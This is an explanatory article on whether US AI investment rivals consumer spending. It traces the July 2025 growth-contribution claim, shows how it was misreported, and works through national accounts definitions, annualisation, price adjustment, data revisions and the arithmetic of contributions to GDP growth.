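# AI investment and consumer spending in the United States: what the comparison measures and whether it signals a bubble

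## Where the comparison comes from and the terms it uses

Since the summer of 2025, economists and journalists have compared American companies' spending on artificial intelligence (AI), mostly on chips, servers and the data centres that house them, with total spending by American households. Many people now say that "AI spending rivals consumer spending", which is far from true in dollar terms. The investment category that analysts usually use as a stand-in for AI was about 4% of gross domestic product (GDP) in the first half of 2025, according to figures from the Harvard economist Jason Furman reported by Fortune (2025). Consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of GDP.

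The original claim was about contributions to GDP growth, not total spending. On the figures available in mid-2025, the increase in AI investment had added more to GDP growth over two quarters than the increase in consumer spending had. This can happen even though AI investment is much smaller, if it grows fast while consumer spending barely grows.

### The original claim

Renaissance Macro Research, a firm that sells economic research to investors, wrote on X on 30 July 2025 that AI capex had so far that year "added more to GDP growth than consumers' spending". Capex is short for capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets, and the firm defined AI capex as "information processing equipment plus software". *Spending on AI data centers is so massive* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reproduces the text of the post. The figures came from the national accounts, the official statistics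 of output, spending and income that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes.

Within days, Christopher Mims, a columnist at the Wall Street Journal, brought the claim to a much larger audience in his column "Silicon Valley's New Strategy: Move Slow and Build Things". Smith (2025), in *Will data centers crash the economy?*, quotes the column, in which Mims cites Neil Dutta, Renaissance Macro's head of economic research, for the statement that AI capex had contributed more to US growth "in the past two quarters than all of consumer spending". Both Mims and Renaissance Macro limited the claim to growth over six months.

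The firm's definition is a rough fit for AI. Information processing equipment includes medical instruments and photocopiers as well as computers, and the software half includes payroll programs as well as software related to language models. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, considers the category too broad for this purpose. It is also too narrow in one respect, because it excludes data-centre buildings, which count as structures. The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* uses different lines from the accounts: data-centre construction, computers and peripheral equipment, and communications equipment. The research group Epoch AI also starts with computers and data-centre construction, but makes its own estimate of networking equipment from market research. A figure for "AI capex" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

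### How the claim changed in retelling

The word "growth" dropped out of the comparison almost at once. On 4 August 2025, Axios wrote in *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that a small number of companies "are spending more than the 340 million American consumers". The same article later gives Dutta's claim correctly, and its own figures rule out the quoted version. Axios put the year's capital expenditure by the biggest technology companies at nearly $400 billion, which is less than $1,200 for each of those 340 million people, and Americans plainly spend more than that in a year.

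Jezebel's *The American Economy Is Shockingly Dependent on AI* (2025) misstates the comparison most seriously. It puts consumer spending at about 70% of GDP and then describes AI capex as "a larger share of the economy", so the two together would exceed 140% of GDP. *AI is Eating the Economy* (2025), from the investment blog A Wealth of Common Sense, describes AI spending as "adding more to GDP than consumer spending". That is right if "adding" refers to the increase since the previous period, but badly wrong if readers take it to mean the total.

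Fortune updated the headline of Lichtenberg's article of 6 August 2025 to make clear, according to a note at the end, that the comparison concerned shares of GDP growth. The headline now refers to data centres taking "a bigger chunk of GDP growth than shopping". The aggregator Briefly, under *Spending on AI data centers is so massive*, lists the article with "now two-thirds of GDP" in the title. That may be the original wording, and if so, it mistakenly gave AI consumer spending's share of GDP. The body of the article also seems to have changed. A licensed reprint from the following day, Allwork.Space's *What If The AI Data Center Boom Crashes The Economy* (2025), describes data centres as drawing in dollars "in a way that rivals consumer spending itself", while the sentence on Fortune's page now ends with "a dominant driver of the economy".

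The confusion continued after the correction. In October 2025 Fortune wrote that the dollar value which data centres contributed to GDP growth "had surpassed U.S. consumer spending for the first time ever". That sentence compares an increase in GDP with total consumer spending. Capital Analytics Associates' *5 reasons why tech-led business investment is pulling the US economy forward*, an article about 2026, repeats the claim nearly word for word.

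Others reported the claim accurately. Ma (2025), in *Massive AI spending has a 'crowding out' effect*, described it as a contribution to growth and explained that it could be true because consumer spending was growing slowly at the time. The claim was still in use in May 2026, when Axios' *AI's $1 trillion risk keeps growing* (2026) worded it correctly. Some striking comparisons of dollar amounts are also accurate. In September 2026, Ma (2026) reported in *U.S. economy hits pivotal milestone* that spending on data centres and other information-processing hardware now exceeds investment in housing.

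It is also a mistake to read the growth claim as a statement about causes, because BEA's accounts only divide up the growth that happened. They don't show what companies and workers would have done, or where interest rates would have been, without an AI boom. They therefore cannot establish the writer Derek Thompson's claim, quoted by Axios, that "GDP is only growing because of AI capex". The newsletter Platypus Economics gives this warning with its own breakdown of growth, and Fortune reported that Furman thought growth was unlikely to have been near zero without the investment.

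### What the accounts count as consumption and investment

GDP is the value of what a country produces in a period. BEA's best-known way of measuring it is to add up spending on final goods and services:

GDP = C + I + G + X − M

Here C is consumer spending, I is private investment, G is government spending on consumption and investment, X is exports and M is imports. The formula subtracts imports because C, I and G include spending on goods made outside the United States. If an American company buys a server from Taiwan for $30,000, investment and imports both rise by $30,000 and GDP does not change. Much AI hardware is imported, so the growth that BEA attributes to investment in it is larger than the resulting growth in American production.

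Consumer spending is officially called personal consumption expenditures (PCE), BEA's measure of consumer purchases of goods and services. PCE is broader than Fortune's word "shopping" suggests, since it includes rent, medical care, insurance, restaurant meals and phone contracts. It also includes purchases made on households' behalf, such as hospital treatment that Medicare pays for, and the rent that homeowners would owe if they were tenants in their own houses.

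Most of the AI spending in the comparison belongs to private fixed investment. BEA's *Chapter 6* (2019), part of the handbook to the accounts, defines fixed assets as produced assets that businesses use repeatedly or continuously in production for more than a year. They include structures, equipment and intellectual property products such as software. Private fixed investment measures both additions to the stock of these assets and replacements for those that wear out. A company that replaces old AI chips with new ones is therefore investing, in BEA's sense, even if its total capacity hardly changes.

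Whether a purchase counts as consumption or investment depends on the buyer and the use as much as on the object. A laptop is investment when a law firm buys it and consumption when a student does. A family's monthly chatbot subscription is consumer spending, while the servers that run the chatbot are investment. Housing is an exception, because a newly built home is investment even when a family buys it to live in. BEA's glossary entry *Fixed investment* explains that the agency treats owner-occupied housing like a business.

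Capex in company reports overlaps with fixed investment in the national accounts but doesn't match it. Amazon's capex includes warehouses. Microsoft's includes data centres in Europe, whereas the American accounts cover only assets in the United States. Companies also buy land, which BEA excludes because nobody produced it. But the accounts cover every private business in the country, including developers and smaller cloud firms that are left off lists of technology giants. The combined capex of four or five hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centres, can therefore be higher or lower than AI investment in the national accounts. Analysts who divide a figure from one source by a total from the other should say so.

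### Annual rates, prices and revisions

BEA publishes most quarterly figures at an annual rate. It multiplies a quarter's dollar amount by four, and it reports growth as how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up the quarter's pace. If the economy grows by *g* in a quarter, the annual rate is (1 + *g*)⁴ − 1, so an annual rate of 3.8% means growth of about 0.9% in the quarter.

Companies do not annualise their quarterly figures. In the passage Smith quotes, Mims reported that the seven largest technology firms had spent $102.5 billion on capex in their most recent quarters. Comparing that with a BEA figure requires multiplying it by four, which gives $410 billion. Menzie Chinn's breakdown of growth in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) also leaves the contributions unannualised, so the bars in his chart are about a quarter of the height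 they would have on BEA's usual scale.

Nominal figures are in the dollars of the time. Real figures are adjusted to remove price changes, and the GDP growth rate that BEA announces is for real GDP. For most of the history of computing, this adjustment made investment in computers look stronger, because prices fell and each dollar bought more. Lately the adjustment has had the opposite effect. Baker (2026) points out in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that the prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. A company whose computer budget grew at that rate would have bought no more equipment than before. The 2025 claim about growth uses real figures. Nominal dollars are better for comparing the size of AI spending with that of consumer spending, because they show what buyers paid and because BEA's real components do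 not add up exactly to real GDP.

The figures also change after publication, so it matters which release, or vintage, a number comes from. Often the change is slight. BEA put growth in the third quarter of 2025 at 4.3% in *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Initial Estimate) and Corporate Profits (Preliminary)* (2025) and at 4.4% a month later, in *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* (2026). For the two quarters behind the Renaissance Macro claim it has been larger:

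| Growth of real GDP, annual rate | First quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| As reported in summer 2025 | −0.5% | 3.0% |
| As reported in October 2026 | 0.1% | 4% |

The older row comes from the newsletter Turing Post and the newer row from *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The economy grew at an annual rate of a little over 1% in the first half of 2025 according to the older figures, and about 2% according to the newer ones. AI's share of growth is calculated by dividing by this rate, so shares calculated in 2025 do not apply to the current data. Figures for the newest quarters are the most likely to be revised. BEA's October 2026 report on the third quarter was the first of three estimates, according to *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026). By late November, the second estimate had raised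 both AI-related investment and AI-related imports, according to Econbrowser.

### Two meanings of "bubble"

People usually cite the comparison because they suspect a bubble, by which they may mean an asset-price bubble or overinvestment. In an asset-price bubble, shares or other assets sell for well above what their future earnings can justify. Overinvestment means that companies build more capacity than will earn back its cost. The two often occur together, since high share prices make it easy to raise money for building, but either can occur alone. Every data centre now under construction could turn a profit and the companies' shares could still be overpriced, if investors paid prices that assumed far larger profits. A company could also waste billions on empty buildings while its shares were priced about right, because investors had already allowed for the waste.

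Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, made a similar distinction when he called the data-centre boom an "industrial bubble" rather than a financial one. According to Fortune, he argued that people will be glad of the computing power whatever happens to the money invested. That is reasonable for society as a whole, but those who financed the buildings could still lose money. Furman (2026) also separates the construction boom from the stock-market boom. *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* simulates their effects on the economy one after the other, and Furman sees the greater risk in the stock market.

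A ratio of AI spending to consumer spending doesn't directly measure either kind of bubble. Detecting an asset-price bubble requires comparing share prices with plausible future profits, and detecting overinvestment requires comparing the cost of the capacity with the revenue it will bring in. The ratio includes neither share prices nor revenue. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In early 2025, American households were worried about their jobs and about tariffs, and their spending grew slowly. If they had felt more confident and spent more, AI's contribution would have looked smaller relative to theirs, even if spending on data centres had been the same.

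## How large AI spending is beside consumer spending

Consumer spending ran at an annual rate of $22,313 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Personal Consumption Expenditures*, a series in FRED, the database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI investment in the United States will total about $581 billion in 2026. That is 2.6% of consumer spending, or about nine and a half days' worth. Other common definitions of AI spending give shares between about 2% and 7%.

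GDP in the same quarter was $33,010 billion, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Q3 2026, Advance Estimate* (2026). Consumer spending (PCE) was therefore 67.6% of GDP, so any dollar amount is about one and a half times as large a share of PCE as of GDP. Many arguments about the size of AI spending come from confusing the two shares.

Both totals come from BEA's first estimate for the quarter. On 25 November, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised annual growth in current-dollar GDP from 5.6% to 6.2%, which implies GDP of about $33,060 billion. BEA also revised consumer spending up. Revisions of this size hardly affect the ratios. If consumer spending were $100 billion higher, a 7% share would fall by 0.03 percentage points.

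### AI spending under five definitions

BEA has no category for AI, so analysts use one of its technology categories, add up what the largest technology companies spend, or build their own estimate. The table shows five such amounts as shares of third-quarter 2026 PCE and GDP.

| Measure | Billions of dollars a year | Share of PCE | Share of GDP | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
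| Computers and peripheral equipment, second quarter of 2026 | 406 | 1.8% | 1.2% | Office computers, ordinary servers | Networking equipment, software, buildings |
| Information processing equipment and software, first quarter of 2026 | 1,562 | 7.0% | 4.7% | Ordinary software, medical instruments | Buildings, power plants |
| Goldman Sachs's estimate of US AI investment in 2026 | 581 | 2.6% | 1.8% | Possibly some leased assets twice | Spending abroad |
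| Hyperscaler capex in 2026, February projection | 646 | 2.9% | 2.0% | Data centres abroad, land, warehouses | Smaller cloud firms, AI developers, many rented sites |
| Hyperscaler capex in 2026, later projection | 794 | 3.6% | 2.4% | As above | As above |

The first row comes from FRED's *Private fixed investment* and the second from FRED's *Private fixed investment in information processing equipment and software*. Both are BEA figures at an annual rate. They are slightly older than the totals they are divided by, so their shares are a little low. Investment in information processing equipment and software was 7.3% of PCE in the same quarter. The February projection is from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, quoted by Edwards (2026) in *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*.

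AI spending is most visible in the figures for computers. American businesses bought $149 billion of computers and peripheral equipment in 2023, and by the second quarter of 2026 they were buying at an annual rate of $406 billion. If demand for other uses had stayed at its 2023 level, AI would account for the $257 billion increase, or about 1.2% of PCE. This is a rough guess, because some of the computers bought in 2023 were already for AI and some of the increase since then reflects higher prices.

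Computer spending has also risen since that quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that computer investment, adjusted for prices, grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. Baker pointed out that computer prices rose at a 13.1% rate. Together, these figures imply that spending in dollars grew by nearly 12% during the quarter, to about $454 billion a year, or 2.0% of PCE.

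The second row is much larger mainly because of software. In the fourth quarter of 2025 the category totalled $1,466 billion. Computers accounted for $325 billion of that, and other information processing equipment for $359 billion, according to FRED. That leaves $782 billion, more than half, for software. It includes accounting packages, hospital record systems and the programs that companies write for their own use, which BEA values largely by programmers' pay. The other equipment includes the networking gear that connects AI chips, but also medical scanners and laboratory instruments.

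Even so, computers account for most of the category's recent growth. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the annual rate of spending on information processing equipment and software rose by $251 billion. Computers made up $161 billion of the increase, or 64%, although they were only about a quarter of total spending in the category. The category is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast AI spending is rising, which is how Renaissance Macro used it, but a poor guide to the amount of AI spending. Dividing the whole category by consumer spending counts several hundred billion dollars of ordinary software as AI.

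Neither BEA category includes data-centre buildings or power stations, and Econbrowser's breakdown of growth in the third quarter of 2026 doesn't separate them out. Adding them would raise the first two shares, but not enough to change the overall comparison, since every $100 billion a year of construction adds 0.45 percentage points to a share of PCE. Power stations are hard to classify because a gas plant that a utility builds for a data centre may also supply a nearby town.

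### What company capex counts

The hyperscaler totals cover a few companies' spending of every kind, anywhere in the world, and they leave out AI developers that buy their own servers. Rented data centres can also be missed or counted twice. If Microsoft rents a building for a few years, the building is part of the landlord's capex and the rent is a running cost for Microsoft, so adding up hyperscaler capex misses the building. But accounting rules treat some long leases much like purchases, with the tenant recording the building as an asset, and some companies include such leases in the capex they report. An analyst who adds the landlord's capex to the tenant's will then count the building twice.

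Goldman Sachs says its own estimate may include some of this double-counting, because companies do not always report these leases separately from hardware purchases. Its worldwide estimate for 2026 is about $1 trillion, covering private companies and smaller firms as well as the hyperscalers. The bank checked that total against company earnings forecasts, government investment data and trade flows, and each gave a similar figure.

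Goldman's American figure, $581 billion, is lower than the $794 billion projected for the hyperscalers alone, even though Goldman counts more companies. This is probably because much of the hyperscalers' money goes to data centres in other countries or to things unrelated to AI. Goldman's figure is in principle the closest match for a comparison with American consumer spending, since it is meant to cover all kinds of AI investment within the United States, but it rests on assumptions that outsiders can't easily check. Hyperscaler capex is easier to verify but less suited to the comparison.

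The choice of measure makes little difference to the main conclusion. Even the sum of the two largest amounts in the table, $1,562 billion and $794 billion, is only 10.6% of consumer spending, and that sum counts many servers twice.

### Why published shares of GDP run from 2% to 8%

Most published estimates of AI investment in 2026 are close to 2% of GDP. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports a forecast of about 2% from TS Lombard, an economic research firm. It also reports that other financial firms' estimates range from $650 billion to $800 billion, or 2% to 2.5% of GDP.

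TS Lombard and Goldman disagree more about the rest of the world than about the United States. TS Lombard expects global spending of $800 billion and attributes more than 80% of it, or at least $640 billion, to the United States. Goldman expects about $1 trillion and attributes 58% of it, or about $580 billion, to the United States. If TS Lombard's share is close to 80%, the two American figures differ by only about 10%. The percentages may differ because one firm counts spending by American companies and the other counts spending in America, which would matter a great deal for a company that builds data centres in several countries.

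Shares of 4% to 5% of GDP usually refer to investment in information processing equipment and software, as does Furman's figure of about 4% for the first half of 2025. This category had reached 4.5% of GDP by the third quarter of that year and has grown faster than the economy since. Figures that put AI investment at 4% of GDP in 2025 and 2% in 2026 measure different things, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the boom has collapsed.

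Adding all of BEA's intellectual property investment to the equipment gives a still broader measure, with a share of roughly 8%. Edwards, for example, describes "intellectual property and software spending" as likely to be linked to AI. Some of it is, since BEA counts research and development as investment and AI companies do a lot of research. But so do drug companies and carmakers, and the category also includes the production of films and television programmes. The 8% share therefore covers technology and research spending in general, and AI accounts for less than half of it.

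Some of the lower figures are ratios to GDP rather than shares of it. Apollo describes hyperscaler capex as about 2% of US GDP, but some of that capex is spent abroad and so is not part of US GDP. The ratio is still useful for judging size, as is comparing a company's sales with the GDP of Portugal.

### Three errors in calculating the ratio

The first error is to compare one quarter's capex with consumer spending at an annual rate. Consumer spending in the third quarter of 2025 was $21,028 billion at an annual rate, or about $5,257 billion in the quarter itself. Dividing Mims's quarterly figure of $102.5 billion by the annual rate gives 0.5%. Dividing it by spending in the quarter gives the correct share, 1.9%, which is four times as large.

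It is just as easy to make the opposite error and annualize a figure twice. BEA's figure of $406 billion for computers in the second quarter of 2026 is already at an annual rate, and businesses spent about $102 billion during those three months. An analyst who multiplied the $406 billion by four would get $1,626 billion, or 7.3% of PCE. The mistake could easily go unnoticed because 7.3% is close to the correct share for the whole technology category.

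The second error is to divide one inflation-adjusted series by another. BEA publishes real spending in "chained 2017 dollars", which it calculates by taking the amount spent in 2017 and applying the growth in quantity in each later period. These figures are good for measuring how fast a category has grown, but not how large it is compared with others, because they leave out changes in relative prices since 2017.

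The third quarter of 2025 shows how much difference this makes:

1. Businesses spent $1,396 billion a year on information processing equipment and software, when GDP was $31,181 billion. The correct share is 4.5%.
2. The category's price index stood at 93.1, with 2017 as 100, according to FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index*. Dividing $1,396 billion by 0.931 gives real spending of $1,499 billion.
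3. Prices across the whole economy had risen by 29% since 2017, so real GDP was only $24,113 billion.
4. Dividing real spending by real GDP gives 6.2%.

The real figures therefore overstate technology's share of the economy by more than a third. The $1,499 billion is roughly what the equipment and software would have cost at 2017 prices, not what buyers paid. Technology was more expensive in 2017 compared with everything else.

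Real components also add up exactly to their total only in the base year. BEA calculates growth between neighbouring periods using the prices of both, then links these growth rates into a chain, so the weights keep changing. This is a particular problem for AI because computer prices have been rising while other technology prices have lagged behind. The price index for computers was 107.8 in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED, 5% higher than a year before. Adjusting for prices therefore makes computer spending look smaller than its dollar amount, although it made the broader category look larger in 2025.

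The third error is to mix vintages, meaning figures published before and after a revision, and its effect depends on the calculation. In April 2026, *Gross Domestic Product*, from Ball State University's Center for Business and Economic Research, listed consumer spending of $21,363 billion for the fourth quarter of 2025. BEA later revised that quarter's figure to $21,269 billion. The technology category's share of consumer spending in that quarter is 6.9% with either number.

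But the difference matters a great deal for changes from one quarter to the next. In the revised data, consumer spending rose by $257 billion between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. Someone who took the fourth-quarter figure from an old download and the first-quarter figure from a new one would find a rise of only $163 billion. Spending on information processing equipment and software rose by $96 billion over the same period. That is 37% of the increase in consumer spending if both consumer figures come from the revised data, and 59% if they come from different vintages. A revision of less than half a per cent in the level of consumer spending produces this gap. The table above also mixes vintages, because its two BEA amounts predate the annual revision of September 2026, but it compares only levels.

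### How far AI spending would have to rise

Consumer spending in the United States is 38 times Goldman's $581 billion figure for AI investment, 28 times the higher projection of hyperscaler capex, and 14 times the whole technology category, which also includes ordinary software.

Consumer spending rose by $1,285 billion in the year to the third quarter of 2026, partly because of higher prices. That increase is more than twice Goldman's estimate of all American AI investment in 2026.

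Spending on computers and peripheral equipment grew by 60% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while consumer spending has been growing by about 6% a year. Few people expect computer spending to catch up with consumer spending, though it would in just under ten years if both rates continued. Goldman expects American AI investment to reach 2.5% of GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. If consumer spending remains about two-thirds of GDP, AI investment in 2028 would be about 4% of consumer spending.

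Fast growth alone would not make AI investment as large as consumer spending, because both are part of the same GDP. On Goldman's estimate, the two together equal about 69% of GDP, and government, housing, other investment and trade account for the rest. If the rest kept its share, AI investment could match consumer spending only when each was about 35% of GDP. Consumer spending's share would have to fall by almost half, unless the country obtained the equipment by importing far more than it exports.

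## How AI investment can match consumer spending in growth

Consumer spending is 14 times as large as investment in information processing equipment and software (the "technology category" in this section). Yet the two added the same amount to US economic growth in the first half of 2025, according to BEA figures from late that year, because investment in the technology category grew much faster.

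### How to calculate a contribution to growth

A category's contribution to GDP growth, in percentage points, is approximately:

contribution = share of nominal GDP × real growth rate

In the second quarter of 2025, consumer spending was about 68% of GDP and grew at a real annual rate of 2.5%, according to figures BEA published in January 2026. Multiplying the two gives a contribution to GDP growth of 1.7 percentage points. The technology category was only about 4.4% of GDP but grew at a rate of 19.7%, which gives 0.87 points.

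BEA's own contributions for the quarter are 1.68 points for consumer spending and 0.80 for technology. The formula overestimates technology's contribution because of compounding. The category grew 4.6% in the quarter, which compounds to 19.7% over a year, but four times 4.6% is only 18.4%. BEA's contributions have to add up to GDP growth, which is slow enough that compounding hardly matters. Multiplying the quarterly growth rate by four is therefore more accurate for a fast-growing category, and gives 0.81 points for technology.

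In the first quarter of 2025, the technology category added 1.30 percentage points to GDP growth, while consumer spending added 0.42. Consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 0.6%. The technology category was 4.1% of GDP and grew by 8.0% in the quarter, or 36% at an annual rate. In dollar terms, technology spending had not risen so fast since IBM launched its personal computers in the 1980s, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026).

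Consumer spending's share of GDP was about 16 times technology's, so technology had to grow about 16 times as fast to contribute as much to GDP growth. It grew more than 50 times as fast in the first quarter and between seven and eight times as fast in the second. Over the two quarters combined, their contributions were equal.

Technology investment can rarely match consumer spending's contribution to growth when households are spending normally. In 2024 consumer spending contributed 2.00 percentage points to growth and technology investment contributed 0.24. Technology investment would have had to grow by almost 50% that year to match consumer spending. Weak consumer spending therefore explains much of the result for early 2025. Part of that weakness came from purchases of motor vehicles and parts, which took 0.31 points off growth in the first quarter of 2025 after adding 0.42 points in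 the previous quarter.

Technology had also added more to growth than consumer spending did in a single quarter before the AI boom. In the first quarter of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, technology added 0.71 points and consumer spending added 0.22.

### Why the dollar increases look so different

In current dollars, consumer spending rose three and a half times as much as technology investment over the same six months, but the difference disappears after adjusting for price changes. The table uses BEA's January 2026 figures, in billions of dollars at an annual rate.

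| | Consumer spending | Technology category |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 20,351 | 1,227 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20,790 | 1,352 |
| Increase in current dollars | 439 | 125 |
| Increase at fourth-quarter 2024 prices | 156 | 159 |

Consumer prices rose by about 1.4% over the two quarters. On $20 trillion of consumer spending, that comes to about $280 billion, or nearly two-thirds of the increase in spending.

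Technology prices fell overall during the same period, so the real increase was larger than the dollar increase. BEA's price measure for software fell by about 5%, while equipment prices rose by about 1%. Software spending rose by $36 billion, but measured at the earlier prices, the increase was $76 billion.

The tie between consumer spending and technology therefore depends on BEA's estimate that software prices fell. If prices had stayed flat and software spending had been the same, software would have contributed about half a percentage point less to growth over the two quarters. The technology total would then have been about 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for consumer spending.

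### The July 2025 claim on three vintages

Renaissance Macro made its claim on 30 July 2025, the day BEA published its first estimate for the second quarter. The table compares the contributions in that release, BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 2nd Quarter 2025 (Advance Estimate)* (2025), with those in the January 2026 figures. Each total is the sum of two annualized quarterly contributions, so halving it gives the average contribution for the six months.

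| Percentage points of GDP growth | Consumer spending | Technology category |
|---|---|---|
| **July 2025 release** | | |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.31 | 1.40 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| Total | 1.29 | 1.92 |
| **January 2026 release** | | |
| First quarter of 2025 | 0.42 | 1.30 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 1.68 | 0.80 |
| Total | 2.10 | 2.10 |

The claim was correct on the July figures, which showed that technology had contributed about one and a half times as much to growth as consumer spending had.

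The claim that technology contributed more to growth than consumer spending stopped being correct less than two months later. In BEA's *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025), published on 25 September, second-quarter growth in consumer spending was 2.5%, up from 1.4% in the July estimate. BEA had received new survey data on services, and the largest changes from its August estimate were in transport, financial services and insurance. A lower estimate of spending on cars offset part of the increase. Technology's contribution for the half-year also rose, but by much less, and the two contributions were now equal to two decimal places.

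The third vintage, the annual revision of September 2026, raised estimated GDP growth for the two quarters from −0.6% and 3.8% to 0.1% and 4% (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). These totals don't settle the claim, because they don't show how much of the revision came from consumer spending and how much from technology. A very small revision would break the tie, since a change of 0.1 percentage points in consumer spending's growth rate in either quarter changes its contribution by about 0.07 points.

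BEA has lowered its figure for consumer spending in the third quarter of 2025 from $21,111 billion to $21,028 billion. If the revision reflects weaker spending in the first half of the year, technology may be ahead again. But it could instead reflect weaker spending in 2024 or in the summer of 2025. Checking the claim on current data requires BEA's revised contributions for the first two quarters of 2025.

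The claim also depends on the period and on the definition of AI investment. Consumer spending contributed more than technology in the second quarter in both data vintages in the table, so technology's strong result for the half-year comes entirely from the first quarter. With a narrower definition of AI investment, the claim fails even on the original data for consumers. BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product* shows that computers and peripheral equipment contributed 0.48 points in the first quarter and 0.38 in the second. Their total of 0.86 points is well below the 1.29 that BEA first reported for consumer spending.

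### Contributions up to the third quarter of 2026

Consumer spending has usually contributed much more to growth since then. The contributions in the next table come from several data vintages, and those marked "about" are estimates made with the formula. Imported equipment is not subtracted from any of the contributions.

| Quarter | GDP growth, annual rate | Consumer spending, points | Technology category, points | Vintage |
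|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | −0.6% | 0.42 | 1.30 | January 2026 |
| 2025, second | 3.8% | 1.68 | 0.80 | January 2026 |
| 2025, third | 4.4% | 2.34 | 0.26 | January 2026 |
| 2025, fourth | 0.5% | 1.30 | about 0.75 | February to April 2026 |
| 2026, first | 2.0% | 1.08 | about 1.2 | April 2026 |
| 2026, second | 2.2% | about 2.6 | about 0.8 | September and October 2026 |
| 2026, third | 4.3% | more than 2.6 | about 1.0 or more | October and November 2026 |

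In the third quarter of 2025, immediately after the half-year on which the claim is based, consumer spending contributed nine times as much to growth as technology investment did. Axios' *GDP report is a much-needed vote of confidence for the economy* (2025) credited that quarter's growth to "good, old-fashioned consumer spending" rather than to a surge in AI investment. Technology investment still grew, but only at an annual rate of about 5%, according to Carpinelli and colleagues.

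For the next two quarters, the consumer figures come from BEA's *2026Q1 (Advance Estimate) Comparisons* (2026). The technology figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 has to be calculated. BEA's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Private Fixed Investment* shows that information processing equipment added 3.76 points to the growth of fixed investment. Fixed investment is about 17.6% of GDP, so this equipment added about 0.66 points to GDP growth. The same method gives 0.17 points for software, using the first estimate in BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real private fixed investment*. But BEA soon cut its figure for the real increase in software from $15.0 billion to $8.1 billion, as the economics blog MishTalk reported. That revision lowers software's contribution to about 0.09 points.

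The first quarter of 2026 is the only later quarter in which technology investment may have matched consumer spending's contribution to GDP growth. Equipment alone contributed about 0.84 percentage points. Spending on the whole technology category rose by $96 billion at an annual rate, which would have added about 1.2 points if its prices were flat. Consumer spending contributed 1.08 points, all of it from services. The technology estimate is too rough to show which contributed more. BEA has since raised its estimate of GDP growth for the quarter to 2.5%, according to *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026).

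Rainey reported that consumer spending then grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in both the second and third quarters. At 67.6% of GDP, it contributed about 2.6 percentage points to growth in each quarter. The second-quarter figure for technology is the least reliable in the table because it comes from an automated summary of BEA data in TrendForce's *United States* (2026). The summary labels the category "equipment and software", but the figure probably covers all business equipment, including trucks and factory machinery, and leaves software out.

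For the third quarter, Wiseman reported growth of 37.4% in information processing equipment and 9.6% in software. Each category makes up roughly 2.4% of GDP, so together they contributed about one percentage point to GDP growth. Rainey, however, attributes the 37.4% growth to computers and related equipment. If the figure covers only that narrower category, technology contributed less.

Those growth rates come from BEA's first estimate, which put GDP growth at 3.4%. The second estimate raised it to 4.3%, mainly because investment and consumer spending were both stronger than BEA had first reported. Combined growth in consumer spending and private fixed investment rose from 4.9% to 5.8%, which adds about 0.8 points to GDP growth. Even if technology accounted for all of that increase, its contribution would be about 1.8 points, well below consumer spending's 2.6.

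Over the seven quarters, consumer spending contributed roughly twice as much to growth as technology did. That is still a large contribution from technology, given how much smaller it is than consumer spending.

### Furman's estimate of growth without technology investment

The best-known calculation of AI's role in growth came from Jason Furman in September 2025. Without information processing equipment and software, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of the year, according to *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025). Furman also calculated that this category accounted for 92% of GDP growth.

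BEA's contribution figures give a considerably lower share. The technology category added an average of 1.05 percentage points over the two quarters, when GDP grew at an annual rate of about 1.6%. That is about two-thirds of growth, leaving about 0.5 points for everything else. Lichtenberg also quotes a Morgan Stanley estimate that spending linked to data centres was adding roughly one percentage point to growth, close to BEA's figure.

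Furman probably got 92% by subtracting amounts in chained 2017 dollars, because that method reproduces both results. Real GDP rose by $184.5 billion over the half-year, and real spending on equipment and software rose by $169.1 billion, which is 92% of that increase. The rest of GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.1%. But BEA warns against using chained dollars to calculate the contribution of a category whose prices are changing quickly relative to others. Chained dollars exaggerate how much software added to growth in 2025, just as they exaggerate technology's share of GDP.

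Technology and consumer spending each accounted for two-thirds of growth. Their shares add up to more than 100% because other parts of the economy, above all businesses' inventories, subtracted from growth. Technology's share therefore doesn't limit consumer spending to the remaining third. Taking either one out of the calculation would leave growth of about 0.5%.

Shares of growth become meaningless when growth is close to zero. BEA (2026) first estimated growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 at 1.4%. BEA has since lowered that estimate to 0.7%, then 0.5%, and now 0.2%. A technology contribution of 0.75 percentage points would be just over half of growth if growth were 1.4%, and nearly four times growth if it were 0.2%.

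### Why subtraction doesn't show growth without the AI boom

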